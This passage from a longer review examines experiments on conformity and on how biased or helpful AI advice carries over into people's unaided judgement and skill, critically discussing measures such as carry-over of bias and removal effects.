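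To test this, Kelman played Black college freshmen one of several recorded interviews about school segregation, in which the speaker came across as powerful over the students, attractive, or credible. The students then answered three questionnaires: one that the speaker would supposedly see, one that only reminded them of the speaker, and one that did neither. As Kelman had predicted, the powerful speaker influenced answers only on the first questionnaire, the attractive speaker on the first two, and the credible speaker on all three. An ECG program can't reward or punish physicians, but they may well find it credible. If Kelman's account is right, they will often believe its diagnoses rather than merely go along with them.

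### Measuring both in the same person

Asch's figures come from different groups of people, so they cannot show whether one person both complies and accepts. The private condition may also understate acceptance, because someone who writes down an answer while everyone else speaks could feel like an outsider and deliberately go against the group.

Sowden and colleagues designed a task to avoid both problems. Each of 21 women sat with three confederates and judged the shade of grey squares on a scale of about 100 points from black to white. The participants believed the study compared typed with spoken answers, so typing an answer did not seem odd. The participant always answered last. On some trials she typed her answer after hearing the others, and on others she said it aloud. The confederates were roughly 15 points off on two-thirds of these trials and about right on the rest.

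Sowden and colleagues measured how much further a participant's answers shifted toward the group when the group was wrong than when it was right:

acceptance = shift when answering privately = 1.53 points

compliance = shift when answering publicly − shift when answering privately = 4.33 − 1.53 = 2.80 points

Participants therefore moved about a tenth of the way toward the wrong answers in private and nearly three-tenths of the way in public. Compliance looks almost twice as large as acceptance. With only 21 people, this difference could easily be due to chance, though the evidence that both occurred is stronger.

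Participants typed their private answers where the group couldn't see them, but only moments after hearing three wrong numbers. Whether people sincerely accept advice is a separate question from how long it affects them. For example, a physician may believe a program's diagnosis of one patient but read the next tracing alone exactly as before. That physician has shown both private acceptance and momentary deference.

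### A retest after the source loses its credibility

In *Following the Crowd*, Edelson and colleagues (2011) used a two-week procedure that added the missing delay and removed people's reason to believe the group.

1. Participants watched a documentary-style film in small groups.
2. Three days later, each took a memory test alone, with two possible answers to every question.
3. Four days after that, they took the test again, but first saw answers that their fellow viewers had supposedly given. For some questions that the participant had originally answered correctly, all of these answers were wrong.
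4. A week later, participants learned that the answers attributed to the others had been random. They then took the test a third time, relying on their own memory of the film.

On the second test, participants gave the group's wrong answer to about 68% of the questions on which the group was unanimously wrong. On the third, they returned to the right answer in about 59% of those cases and repeated the error in about 41%, so the error persisted on about 28% of all the questions on which the group was unanimously wrong.

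If participants had still trusted the group in the third test, they could have repeated its answers because four people seemed more likely to be right than one. Learning that the answers were random removed that reason, along with any reason to please the group. It also gave participants no clue to the correct answer. If the researchers had said that the answers were deliberately false, participants could have chosen the opposite answer each time and been right without remembering anything.

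The retest identifies errors that persist after their source is discredited, but it can't show that the errors that disappeared were insincere. Edelson, Shemesh and colleagues (2014), in *Opposing Effects of Oxytocin on Overt Compliance and Lasting Changes to Memory*, call these errors "public conformity", but some may have been honest. A participant unsure of a detail might have sincerely believed four other witnesses, then sensibly changed back on learning that their answers meant nothing.

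Repeated errors may also have causes other than altered memory. After two weeks, some participants would have forgotten the detail and guessed, and a guess between two answers is wrong half the time. Participants may also have repeated an answer they remembered giving the week before. The 2014 experiment included questions for which participants saw nobody else's answers, which give an estimate of how many errors forgetting alone produces.

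That experiment used the same procedure to test the hormone oxytocin. Half of the 92 men saw answers attributed to fellow viewers, and half saw answers attributed to four computer programs. The main analysis left out 29 participants, mostly because they became suspicious, but including them did not significantly change the results. Among men who saw fellow viewers' answers, those given oxytocin went along with wrong answers about 6 percentage points more often than those given a placebo. Errors that disappeared on the final test rose by about 13 points, while errors that persisted fell by about 7.5. Oxytocin did not have this effect on men who saw the computers' answers.

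The men always received the placebo first, so the researchers relied on the computer group and other controls to rule out an order effect. If the result is right, people can defer more during a session but retain less of the influence afterwards. The rate at which people follow advice would then be a poor measure of how much their judgement had changed.

### Three days, or six weeks

*Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014) varied the delay before students rated the same faces again. Chinese college students first rated the attractiveness of 280 faces on an eight-point scale and, after each rating, saw what they believed was the average given by 200 other students. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, this average matched the student's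 own rating for a quarter of the faces and was one to three points higher or lower for the rest. The students returned to rate the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months.

In a study by Huang and colleagues, students who rated faces again one or three days after seeing a group's ratings had moved toward the group, but those who returned after seven days or three months showed no such effect. Compliance is unlikely to explain the early shift, because the students were rating hundreds of faces again days after seeing the group's opinion of each. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the effect as a short-term change in privately held views.

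Social influence can still affect judgments after three days. In *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods*, people who had seen ratings suggesting that their peers preferred healthy food still rated unhealthy food lower three days later than people who had seen no ratings (3.95 against 4.60). This was also true for new pictures, so the influence had spread beyond the items they had seen with a peer rating.

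Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, found a much longer effect. Participants sorted dot patterns that ranged from radial, like the spokes of a wheel, to concentric, like its rim. Across 450 trials, they also saw computer-generated choices that were presented as a partner's. The natural boundary between the two categories was at 45 degrees on the researchers' scale, but the partner's choices placed it at 60. Participants' own boundary moved from about 46 degrees to 56. Those who worked alone or with an unbiased partner showed no clear change.

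Six weeks later, 17 of the people who had the biased partner took the test again, and their line was still at about 56 degrees. They were as good as before at telling similar patterns apart, so in signal detection terms their criterion had shifted without a change in sensitivity. The retest had no control group, but people seem unlikely to have drifted so far toward the partner's line on their own.

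Huang's students saw one number for each of 280 faces and would have had to remember a separate opinion about each, while Zhan's participants saw the same bias hundreds of times and could learn it as a single rule. Zhan's participants also never learned which answers were correct, which may have made the partner's rule easier to adopt, but a second group that had first practised the task for days with correct answers still moved by more than 5 degrees. If the repeated bias explains the results, a program that keeps making the same kind of mistake is more likely to leave a lasting effect than one that makes unrelated mistakes.

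### Regression to the mean

People's ratings can also move toward a group's without any influence. Suppose a student's settled opinion of a face is 7 out of 8, but on any given day the student might say 6, 7 or 8. If the student happens to say 8, the scale stops there, so the researchers show a lower group average, say 6. When the student rates the face again, the rating will on average be 7. That is halfway to the group's rating, a weight of advice of 0.5, even if the student ignored the group. The reverse happens at the bottom of the scale.

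This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, demonstrated the problem by telling 13 students that a group average was on the screen but invisible, while a computer secretly assigned an average to each face. The students rated the faces again 30 minutes later. In the standard analysis, they had significantly conformed to numbers they had never seen. Once Yu and Chen took account of the first ratings, the effect disappeared. They also report that Huang's data had seemed to show influence after three months until the researchers made the same correction.

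One way to correct for regression to the mean is to compare only faces that started with similar ratings. This can discard real influence, since people who have just given an extreme rating may pay more attention to what others think. A better control is a randomly chosen group that rates the faces twice without seeing anyone else's ratings. Both groups' ratings should regress equally, so any extra change among people who saw other people's ratings is due to influence.

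*Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons, 2015) compared women who had seen group ratings with a control group, using 54 women in all. In the control group, the second rating fell by 0.37 points for each point that the first rating was above the woman's own average. When the researchers subtracted this expected change from the results of the women who had seen group ratings, the average conformity score fell from 0.235 to 0.100. Regression toward the mean therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent conformity, and the remainder was real conformity.

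Retests of machine advice would have the same problem, even on a scale with no upper limit. A nurse who happens to overestimate a heart rate will usually see a lower number from the device, and the nurse's next estimate will probably be lower too, even if the device had no influence.

### What carries over to machine advice

Researchers could use the same retests in new studies of machine advice, but they can't assume that people follow machines for the same reasons.

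The clearest difference between conformity experiments and automated advice is the wish to fit in. *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes* reports that people who were more afraid of being judged badly changed their preferences more when answering in public (a correlation of 0.34), but there was no clear relationship when they answered in private. A physician alone with an ECG program has no group to please, so the compliance that Asch and Sowden measured may not be a good predictor of how physicians treat the program's advice.

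Other people may still be watching, though. A physician may accept a doubtful diagnosis because the hospital records every disagreement with the program, or because overruling the program would be hard to defend if the patient were harmed. The physician would then be complying with an employer or a court, and could do so for years without believing the program.

Participants may also try to please the researcher. *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour* reports experiments in which people became more generous or more selfish after learning the choices of an extremely generous or selfish agent, even when the agent was a computer. With the computer, the change came mainly from people who tended to comply with authority, and they seemed to be doing what they thought the experimenter expected. Turning the machine off doesn't remove this motive if the same experimenter runs the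 retest.

Discrediting the source is also harder with a real machine. Edelson's participants could believe that a set of answers had been random, but physicians would have good reason to doubt that a program they had used successfully for years had given random answers. Physicians who did believe it might also abandon correct things they had learned from the program. Researchers could instead reveal only which diagnoses had been wrong, but that would give away the answers, so they would have to retest the physicians on new tracings.

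## Tests for errors that people repeat after biased advice stops

People retested on new cases have no earlier answer to repeat, but researchers can still recognise the influence of advice if it was wrong in a consistent way. Suppose an ECG program reports fibrillation whenever extra heartbeats make the rhythm irregular. If physicians who have used the program make that mistake on new tracings with the program off, and physicians who never used it seldom do, the mistake very probably came from the program.

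A drop in overall accuracy would be weaker evidence, because tiredness and loss of skill also lower accuracy. But a tired physician should miss real fibrillation as well as report it falsely. A program's bias should increase one kind of error, in one direction, on one type of tracing. The measure is again a difference between groups, this time with everyone working unaided:

carry-over of bias = rate of the program's error among people who had the program − rate among people who never had it

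The test works best when people rarely make the error on their own. It cannot detect the influence of good advice, because people could have reached the right answer without it.

### An invented disease and a biased aid

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used this logic in experiments on a made-up disease, "Lindsay Syndrome". Participants saw pictures of tissue samples, each with 2,500 cells in dark pink or light yellow. Under the instructions, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark and negative if most were light. The colours were reversed for half of the participants. Everyone had to sort at least five of six practice samples correctly before starting.

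Each sample had 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% or 20% dark cells. The researchers showed the aided group a "positive" or "negative" label above each sample and presented it as an AI system's recommendation. In the first two experiments, the labels were right for 50 of the 60 samples, but all ten samples with 40% dark cells were wrongly labelled "positive". In Experiment 1, none of those ten appeared among the first ten samples, so people had time to form a good impression of the system.

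Experiment 1, with 169 psychology students, tested only whether people would follow the wrong labels and had no unaided phase. In Experiment 2, 199 people recruited online classified 60 samples either with or without the aid, then all classified another 25 without it. In Experiment 3, all 197 people classified 40 samples with the aid and 40 without it, some starting with the aid and others without. The table gives the error rates on samples with 40% dark cells.

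| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, aided | 22% with aid | none |
| Experiment 1, never aided | 7% | none |
| Experiment 2, aided first | 35% with aid | 18% without |
| Experiment 2, never aided | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, aided first | 37% with aid | 33% without |
| Experiment 3, aided second | 7% without | 37% with aid |

In Experiment 2, the carry-over was 13 percentage points (18% minus 5%), a little under half the aid's effect while it was on. The errors were also one-sided. Samples with 60% dark cells are just as close to an even split, but the same people misclassified only 2% of them.

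The unaided phase of Experiment 2 included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the instructions did not say how to classify. People who had used the aid put 58% of these samples in the category that the aid had wrongly favoured, while people who had not used it put 43% there. The aid had therefore influenced how people classified a type of sample that it had never labelled.

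Experiment 3 had no group that worked unaided throughout. The nearest comparison for the 33% is the 7% error rate of the people who began without the aid, a carry-over of 26 percentage points. Practising alone first did not protect people from the aid's errors, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. Once those people got the aid, they made as many errors as the people who had started with it.

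About 81% of people in Experiment 3 said they had noticed mistakes in the labels. Even if the other 19% had followed every wrong label, they could not have produced an error rate of 37% by themselves, so some people must have noticed that the aid made mistakes and still followed it. People also differed widely. In the unaided phase, the mean error rate was 33% with a standard deviation of 38 points, which suggests that some people repeated the error nearly every time and others hardly ever.

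### Medical students and warnings

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated Experiment 2 with 86 medical students in their first or third year. Students with the aid misclassified 35% of the samples the aid got wrong, compared with 1% for students without it. After the aid was removed, the rates were 26% and 1%. On samples with equal numbers of cells, 76% of the previously aided students' answers went in the aid's direction, compared with 39% in the control group.

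These trainees also learned something useful. On all the other samples, they made almost no errors unaided, while the control group made errors on 2% of them. This gain is less certain than the bias because the task left little room for improvement.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three more experiments with 60 aided samples followed by 25 unaided ones. In the first, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about accuracy.

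| What students read | Errors with the aid | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The only clear difference between groups was in the second half of the aided phase, when students who read that the aid was wrong 20% of the time made fewer errors than students who read nothing about accuracy. The three groups did not differ significantly after the aid was turned off. The paper recommends stressing the error rate rather than the accuracy. Its figures suggest that this works better, but the two wordings did not differ significantly.

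The second experiment tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Among 198 people, those who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the critical samples with the aid and 14% without it. Those who did not read the warning made errors on about 30% with the aid and 28% without it.

In the third experiment, with 243 people, the warning had much less effect while the aid was on. Warned people misclassified 32% of the critical samples and unwarned people 35%, while people who read the warning but never had the aid misclassified 4%. In the unaided phase, the rates were 15%, 24% and 6% respectively. The paper concludes that the warning reduced carry-over, because only the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had the aid. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. The two experiments together make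 a modest benefit likely, though its size is very uncertain.

The experiments with an unaided comparison group also allow an estimate of how much of the aid's effect remained. The last column below divides the extra errors after the aid was turned off by the extra errors while it was on.

| Experiment | Errors with the aid | Errors afterwards | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
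| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 2 | 35% | 18% | 45% |
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 3 | 37% | 33% | 87% |
| Vicente and colleagues, medical students | 35% | 26% | 74% |
| *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Experiment 3, no warning | 35% | 24% | 58% |
| *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Experiment 3, warning | 32% | 15% | 32% |

People followed the wrong labels at almost the same rate in all five groups, but their error rates after the advice stopped ranged from 15% to 33%. The groups differed in several ways, and some of the variation must be chance. Still, measuring only how often people followed the aid would have given researchers little idea of how much of its bias people would repeat.

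### First answers that drift toward a biased system

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) looked for a similar influence while people were still using the AI. They recorded each person's answer to a new case before showing them the AI's answer. People could not have been copying the AI on that case, so any drift in these first answers must have come from earlier cases.

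In Glickman and Sharot's first task, people saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Although exactly half of the sets were more sad, an initial group of 50 people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and the program exaggerated the slight bias, choosing "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

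Another 50 people chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with this program. In each of 300 further trials, they gave a first answer, saw the program's answer and decided whether to change their own. On average, 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", a shift of 0.84 standard deviations. The share rose from about 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last.

People who saw other people's answers instead showed no clear shift. This could be because the answers came from humans or because they were less biased than the program's, with about 55% being "more sad". Glickman and Sharot therefore swapped the labels for two more groups, so that one group believed the program's answers came from a person and the other believed a person's answers came from an AI.

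| Source of the answers | What people were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Program | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points |

Both the answers and the label contributed to the drift. The label had a much stronger effect on whether people changed an answer after a disagreement. People who believed they were working with an AI changed their answers in about a third of disagreements, whether the program or other people supplied the answers they saw, but their own first answers moved more than twice as far when the program supplied them.

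In the second task, people estimated what percentage of the dots on a display were moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated this by about 25 points on average. After 30 trials with each of three algorithms (this one, an accurate one and an erratic one), 120 people overestimated by 2.7 points with the biased algorithm, compared with 0.6 at the start (an effect of 0.28 standard deviations). In a longer version, 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm overestimated by 5 points on average, and their bias grew by about a point with each block. The accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. People said it had influenced them more than the biased one had, although the two had equal influence by Glickman and Sharot's measures.

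The order of the blocks gives a hint about how long the bias lasted. For two-thirds of the 120 people, the erratic algorithm came directly after the biased one. If the bias had carried over strongly, it should have appeared in the erratic block, but people's average there was not clearly different from where they had started. They knew the algorithm was new, and its errors did not lean either way, so the bias may have faded because new advice replaced the biased advice.

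*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports a similar drift in a diagnosis task. People who received advice from a biased AI gave steadily higher estimates for dengue, even before they saw the advice on each case. Estimates fell when the AI was balanced.

When people's first answers drift toward a program's bias, measures that compare first and final answers become harder to interpret. Someone who has fully adopted the bias will give the program's answer before seeing it, leaving no disagreement and no switch to count. In a long session, the switch fraction could fall because people are resisting the program or because they have come to think like it. Researchers can tell which by checking whether first answers have moved toward the program's over the session.

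Only Glickman and Sharot's third task measured people's choices after the AI's output was no longer shown. They asked 100 people to pick, from six faces, the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half then looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85% of the pictures showed White men. Afterwards, this group chose White men 38% of the time, up from 32%. The other half looked at abstract patterns, and their choices hardly changed. The difference between the groups was 0.46 standard deviations.

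### What people carried over

All these results show carry-over rather than lasting change. The second and third experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* took about 13 or 14 minutes in total, so people began the unaided phase within minutes of seeing the last label. Vicente and Matute wrote in 2023 that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their experiments cannot show this.

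It is also unclear what people carried over. Vicente and Matute consider whether people who had leaned on the labels needed time to start looking carefully again. If so, errors should have fallen during the unaided phase, but in Experiment 3 they did not clearly fall. Inattention should also have led people to misclassify samples with 60% dark cells, which they almost never did. Readjustment may have played some part, but it cannot explain why the errors went in one direction.

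Their other explanation is that people learned a new criterion. In signal detection terms, people may have moved their dividing line from 50% dark cells to somewhere between 30% and 40%. They would then still call a sample with 30% dark cells negative, but call samples with 40% or 50% positive. This explanation fits the results well.

The results would also fit a rule that people could put into words, such as "if it's close, say positive", or memory for examples. No two samples were identical, so people could not have relied on particular pictures, but they could have remembered how the aid labelled similar ones. Vicente and Matute treat the responses to samples with 50% dark cells as evidence that people had learned from the aid's bias in a general way, but memory for examples could also explain those responses. The aid had labelled the nearest samples on both sides, those with 40% and 60%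 dark cells, as positive, and a person who remembered those labels would call a 50% sample positive as well.

Changing the cells' colours could show whether people had learned a rule in words or were remembering samples. They could apply a rule to blue and green cells, but memories of pink and yellow samples would help less. The difference matters for a retest a month later, because people might remember a simple rule long after forgetting the samples.

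People may also have repeated the aid's errors because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, or that the aid had been wrong about a whole type of sample. Someone who noticed the AI repeatedly labeling these samples positive could reasonably have decided that they had misunderstood the instructions, and used the AI's answers to learn how to do the task.

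The medical students who repeated more of the aid's errors when working without it also rated it as more accurate (a correlation of 0.61). This fits sincere belief better than a wish to please, although the students may also have rated the aid highly to justify having followed it. In Experiment 3 of the 2023 study, errors and ratings were unrelated. Glickman and Sharot paid bonuses for good performance in the tasks with faces and dots, so a wish to please is less likely there. They also point out that it can be rational for people to adopt the bias of a system that seems better than they are.

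Edelson's memory experiment dealt with this problem by discrediting the source before the final test. Before the unaided phase, Vicente and Matute could have told people that the aid had made systematic mistakes, without saying on which samples, and paid them for each correct answer. Any errors that people still repeated would be much harder to attribute to politeness or a reasonable belief in the aid.

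### From an invented disease to real diagnosis

Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI* reports two medical specialists' reactions to the 2023 study. Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard Medical School, called the design "almost flawless" as psychology but thought it had very limited implications for physicians and the tools they use. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology agreed and said the premise did not match medical imaging.

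Their doubts are reasonable. An experienced radiologist has seen thousands of images before using a given program, and sometimes learns from a biopsy or a colleague that a reading was wrong. Vicente and Matute's participants had 12 practice samples and no corrections after that. The replication with medical students does not answer the objection, because the disease was fictitious and the students could have no prior expertise in it.

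But the experiments also made the aid's errors unusually easy to resist. People had an exact rule they could check every label against, and they made few mistakes when they worked alone. Vicente and colleagues argue that a biased system could do more harm in complex cases, where its errors are harder to see. Whether expertise or difficulty matters more has to be tested, and records of clinicians who appear to have picked up a model's criteria provide more direct evidence than experiments with an invented disease.

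The same test could in principle apply outside medicine. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Scientific American that police officials in Santa Cruz, which banned predictive policing software in 2020, may have absorbed its likely bias over years of use. To test this, researchers would need to know which areas the software had wrongly favoured, and whether Santa Cruz officials still favoured those areas more than officials elsewhere who had never used it.

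Several experiments have reproduced the basic finding, although Vicente and Matute ran most of them with the same invented disease. None of these experiments retested people on a later day, and Glickman and Sharot say it is an open question whether the bias persists. The closest evidence is Zhan's six-week retest with dot patterns, but Zhan's participants had hundreds of trials with a biased partner, while Vicente and Matute's saw only ten wrong labels. Ten wrong labels may be enough to change how someone sorts the next 25 samples but too few to have an effect a month later.

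## Tests of unaided work immediately after assistance ends

Vicente and Matute could trace people's later mistakes to their aid because the aid was wrong in a consistent way. A chatbot that does sums or writes code is usually right, so it leaves no characteristic error to look for. The worry is instead that people who use it will be less able to do the work themselves. Removal tests measure this as a difference between two groups:

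removal effect = average unaided score of people who had the assistant − average unaided score of people who never had it

Tests vary in length and difficulty, so researchers often divide this difference by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how spread out they are. By convention, 0.2 standard deviations is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

A removal effect can be negative even when everyone improved. Suppose two groups of trainees each start out reading 60 of 100 tracings correctly. After a morning's practice, the group that worked alone reads 70 correctly and the group that used a program reads 65. The removal effect is −5, although both groups improved. It would also be −5 if the group that worked alone had stayed at 60 and the group that used the program had fallen to 55. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to test people before the assistance begins as well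 as after it ends.

### Fractions and reading passages

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States. In Experiment 1, people worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, although the instructions had said that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems. Everyone did the last three alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

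Experiment 2 repeated this with 11 practice problems. Experiment 3 used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test, with five practice questions and three unaided test questions.

| Unaided test | Experiment 1, fractions | Experiment 2, fractions | Experiment 3, reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, had AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
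| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, had AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Removal effect on solving, in standard deviations | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |

The difference in solve rate was statistically significant in all three experiments. The difference in skip rate was significant in Experiments 1 and 3 but not in Experiment 2, where chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

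Experiment 1 produced the largest effect but is the least trustworthy. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, since they might not know how to work with fractions at all. But people in the AI group who couldn't work with fractions could get the answers from GPT-5 and stay in. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, which would raise its average even if AI did no harm. This could account for the whole gap, since both groups would have averaged about 55% if everyone had stayed in and the excluded people had solved none of the test problems.

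In Experiment 2, the researchers gave participants three easy problems before anyone had AI and excluded those who solved none. Exclusion rates were now similar, at 11.7% in the AI group and 12.9% in the group without it, and the gap in solve rates was 6 percentage points instead of the 17 in Experiment 1. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, the gap was 7 points (78% in the AI group, 85% in the other). Experiment 3 used one reading question to screen people in the same way. The harm to unaided work therefore remains after this correction, but for fractions it is much smaller than Experiment 1 suggested.

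Some details of the design may still have favoured the control group. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem that the control group had attempted without help a few minutes earlier. In Experiment 2, the instructions also urged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time. People already working on paper are more likely to work out the last problems properly.

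Liu and colleagues tested all participants as soon as the assistant was removed, so their results are evidence that the impairment carries over into unaided work, but not that it lasts. They state that they do not know whether it persists for hours or days.

### School mathematics and a programming library

Most adults learned fractions years ago, but assistance could matter more to people who are still learning a subject, because they learn it through practice. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study took place in about fifty ordinary classes, over four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. Students practised problems and then took an exam without AI in the same session, so this experiment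 also measured carry-over.

One group practised with GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave students hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. GPT Base raised grades on the practice problems by 48%, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group. Students who had used GPT Tutor matched the control group, KQED reported, so their higher practice grades did not lead to higher exam scores. A teacher could not have told from the practice grades alone which students were learning.

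*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested professional skills in 52 programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them, and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had a chatbot that could write the full, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas they had just used, which involved finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts, but not writing code.

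The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The largest gap was in finding errors, the skill people most need to check AI-written code. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the chatbot.

The programmers' drop was larger in relative terms than the one in Turkey, although reports often describe both as 17%. Bastani and colleagues' figure is relative, so a student who would have scored 60 scored about 50. The programmers' scores were 17 percentage points lower than the control group's average, a drop of about a quarter, or 0.74 standard deviations. With only 26 people in each group, this estimate is imprecise. The control group may also have had a small advantage by chance, since six of its members had perfect scores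 on a preliminary quiz about this style of programming, compared with three in the AI group.

### Experiments that found no harm

Other experiments found no harm after the assistant was gone, and some found benefits. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a problem in a business, such as a café. They had to find the cause using a report with a chart and a table, then propose a solution. Half had a chatbot, which raised the scores of less educated people by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated people by 0.83, closing three-quarters of the gap between them.

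Without AI, everyone then had to explain the cause of the problem to the boss, who had not yet read the email, and answer two multiple-choice questions about the report. Less educated people who had used the chatbot scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. More educated people who had used it scored 0.07 higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

This is a weaker test of independence than three new fraction problems, because the questions were about the case people had just worked on. Someone who had read the chatbot's diagnosis only had to remember it. The whole gain came from the question about the cause, and none came from the multiple-choice questions. For this reason, Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the gain learning. They also estimate that 13% of the control group secretly used AI and 16% of those with the chatbot ignored it. Both would make any effect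 look smaller than it was.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a clearer benefit. In supervised sessions, they gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some students could use any AI tools, and others could use none. On a short test immediately afterwards, taken without AI, students who had not been allowed AI got 56.3% of the questions right. Those who had been allowed it scored 6.7 percentage points higher, or 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the advantage remained a week later.

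Cheating may have inflated the immediate result. About 5% of the control group broke the rules during the test, for example by looking things up, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among students who had been allowed to use AI. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could explain about 2.2 points of the 6.7-point gain. The remaining 4.5 points would be too small a gain to distinguish from chance in a study of this size.

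The benefit is still plausible because the AI took over a different task from the one tested. It could write parts of the essay, but the test covered facts and concepts. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, so they may have had more time for what the test covered. In the fraction experiments, by contrast, GPT-5 did the work that people later had to do alone.

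*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports game experiments in which people also had to do the same kind of work alone after getting help, but they did no worse than people who had not been helped. People finished a game of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs, from a set position. Some had a chatbot with access to the best next move. They ended this game with 27.3 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for people without the chatbot. Everyone then played two similar positions alone. The 111 people who had used the chatbot held 0.25 more discs on average than the 100 who had not, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more.

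That interval rules out a large loss, but its lower end corresponds to about −0.2 standard deviations, roughly the effect in Liu's second experiment, so the two results may be compatible. Siyan and colleagues also selected people who were good at writing instructions for an AI and required them to send the chatbot at least five messages, so their results may not apply to people who paste in a question and copy the reply. Although the chatbot users played no better on their own, they rated their unaided performance higher than the other group rated theirs.

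Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured people's skill before and after they had help. They asked 124 people to put six objects in order using a set of clues. In the middle phase, some could give up a small number of points, set at either a lower or a higher level, to learn where one object belonged. People used the help about twice as often when it took fewer points, though even this difference was statistically weak.

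| Help in the middle phase | Gain in correct objects per minute | Average time per puzzle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

Every group improved. The group with cheap help improved least, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Wu and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a smaller gain, and even then the result met only a lenient standard (p < 0.10). All three groups were about equally accurate in the last phase, but the group with cheap help was slower, and the evidence for this is stronger.

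The next table shows the results on a common scale. Contractor and Reyes calculated the figure for the Turkish students, and the figure for the logic puzzles is a rough conversion from Wu's test statistic.

| Experiment | What people did without AI | Removal effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on a new programming library | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Reading questions | −0.42 |
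| Wu and colleagues, cheap help | Logic puzzles | about −0.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Fraction problems | −0.20 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Mathematics exam | −0.19 |
| Siyan and colleagues | Othello positions | +0.08 |
| Cruces and colleagues, more educated | Questions about the same case | +0.07 |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated | Questions about the same case | +0.17 |
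| Contractor and Reyes | Questions about the topic they had studied | +0.27 |

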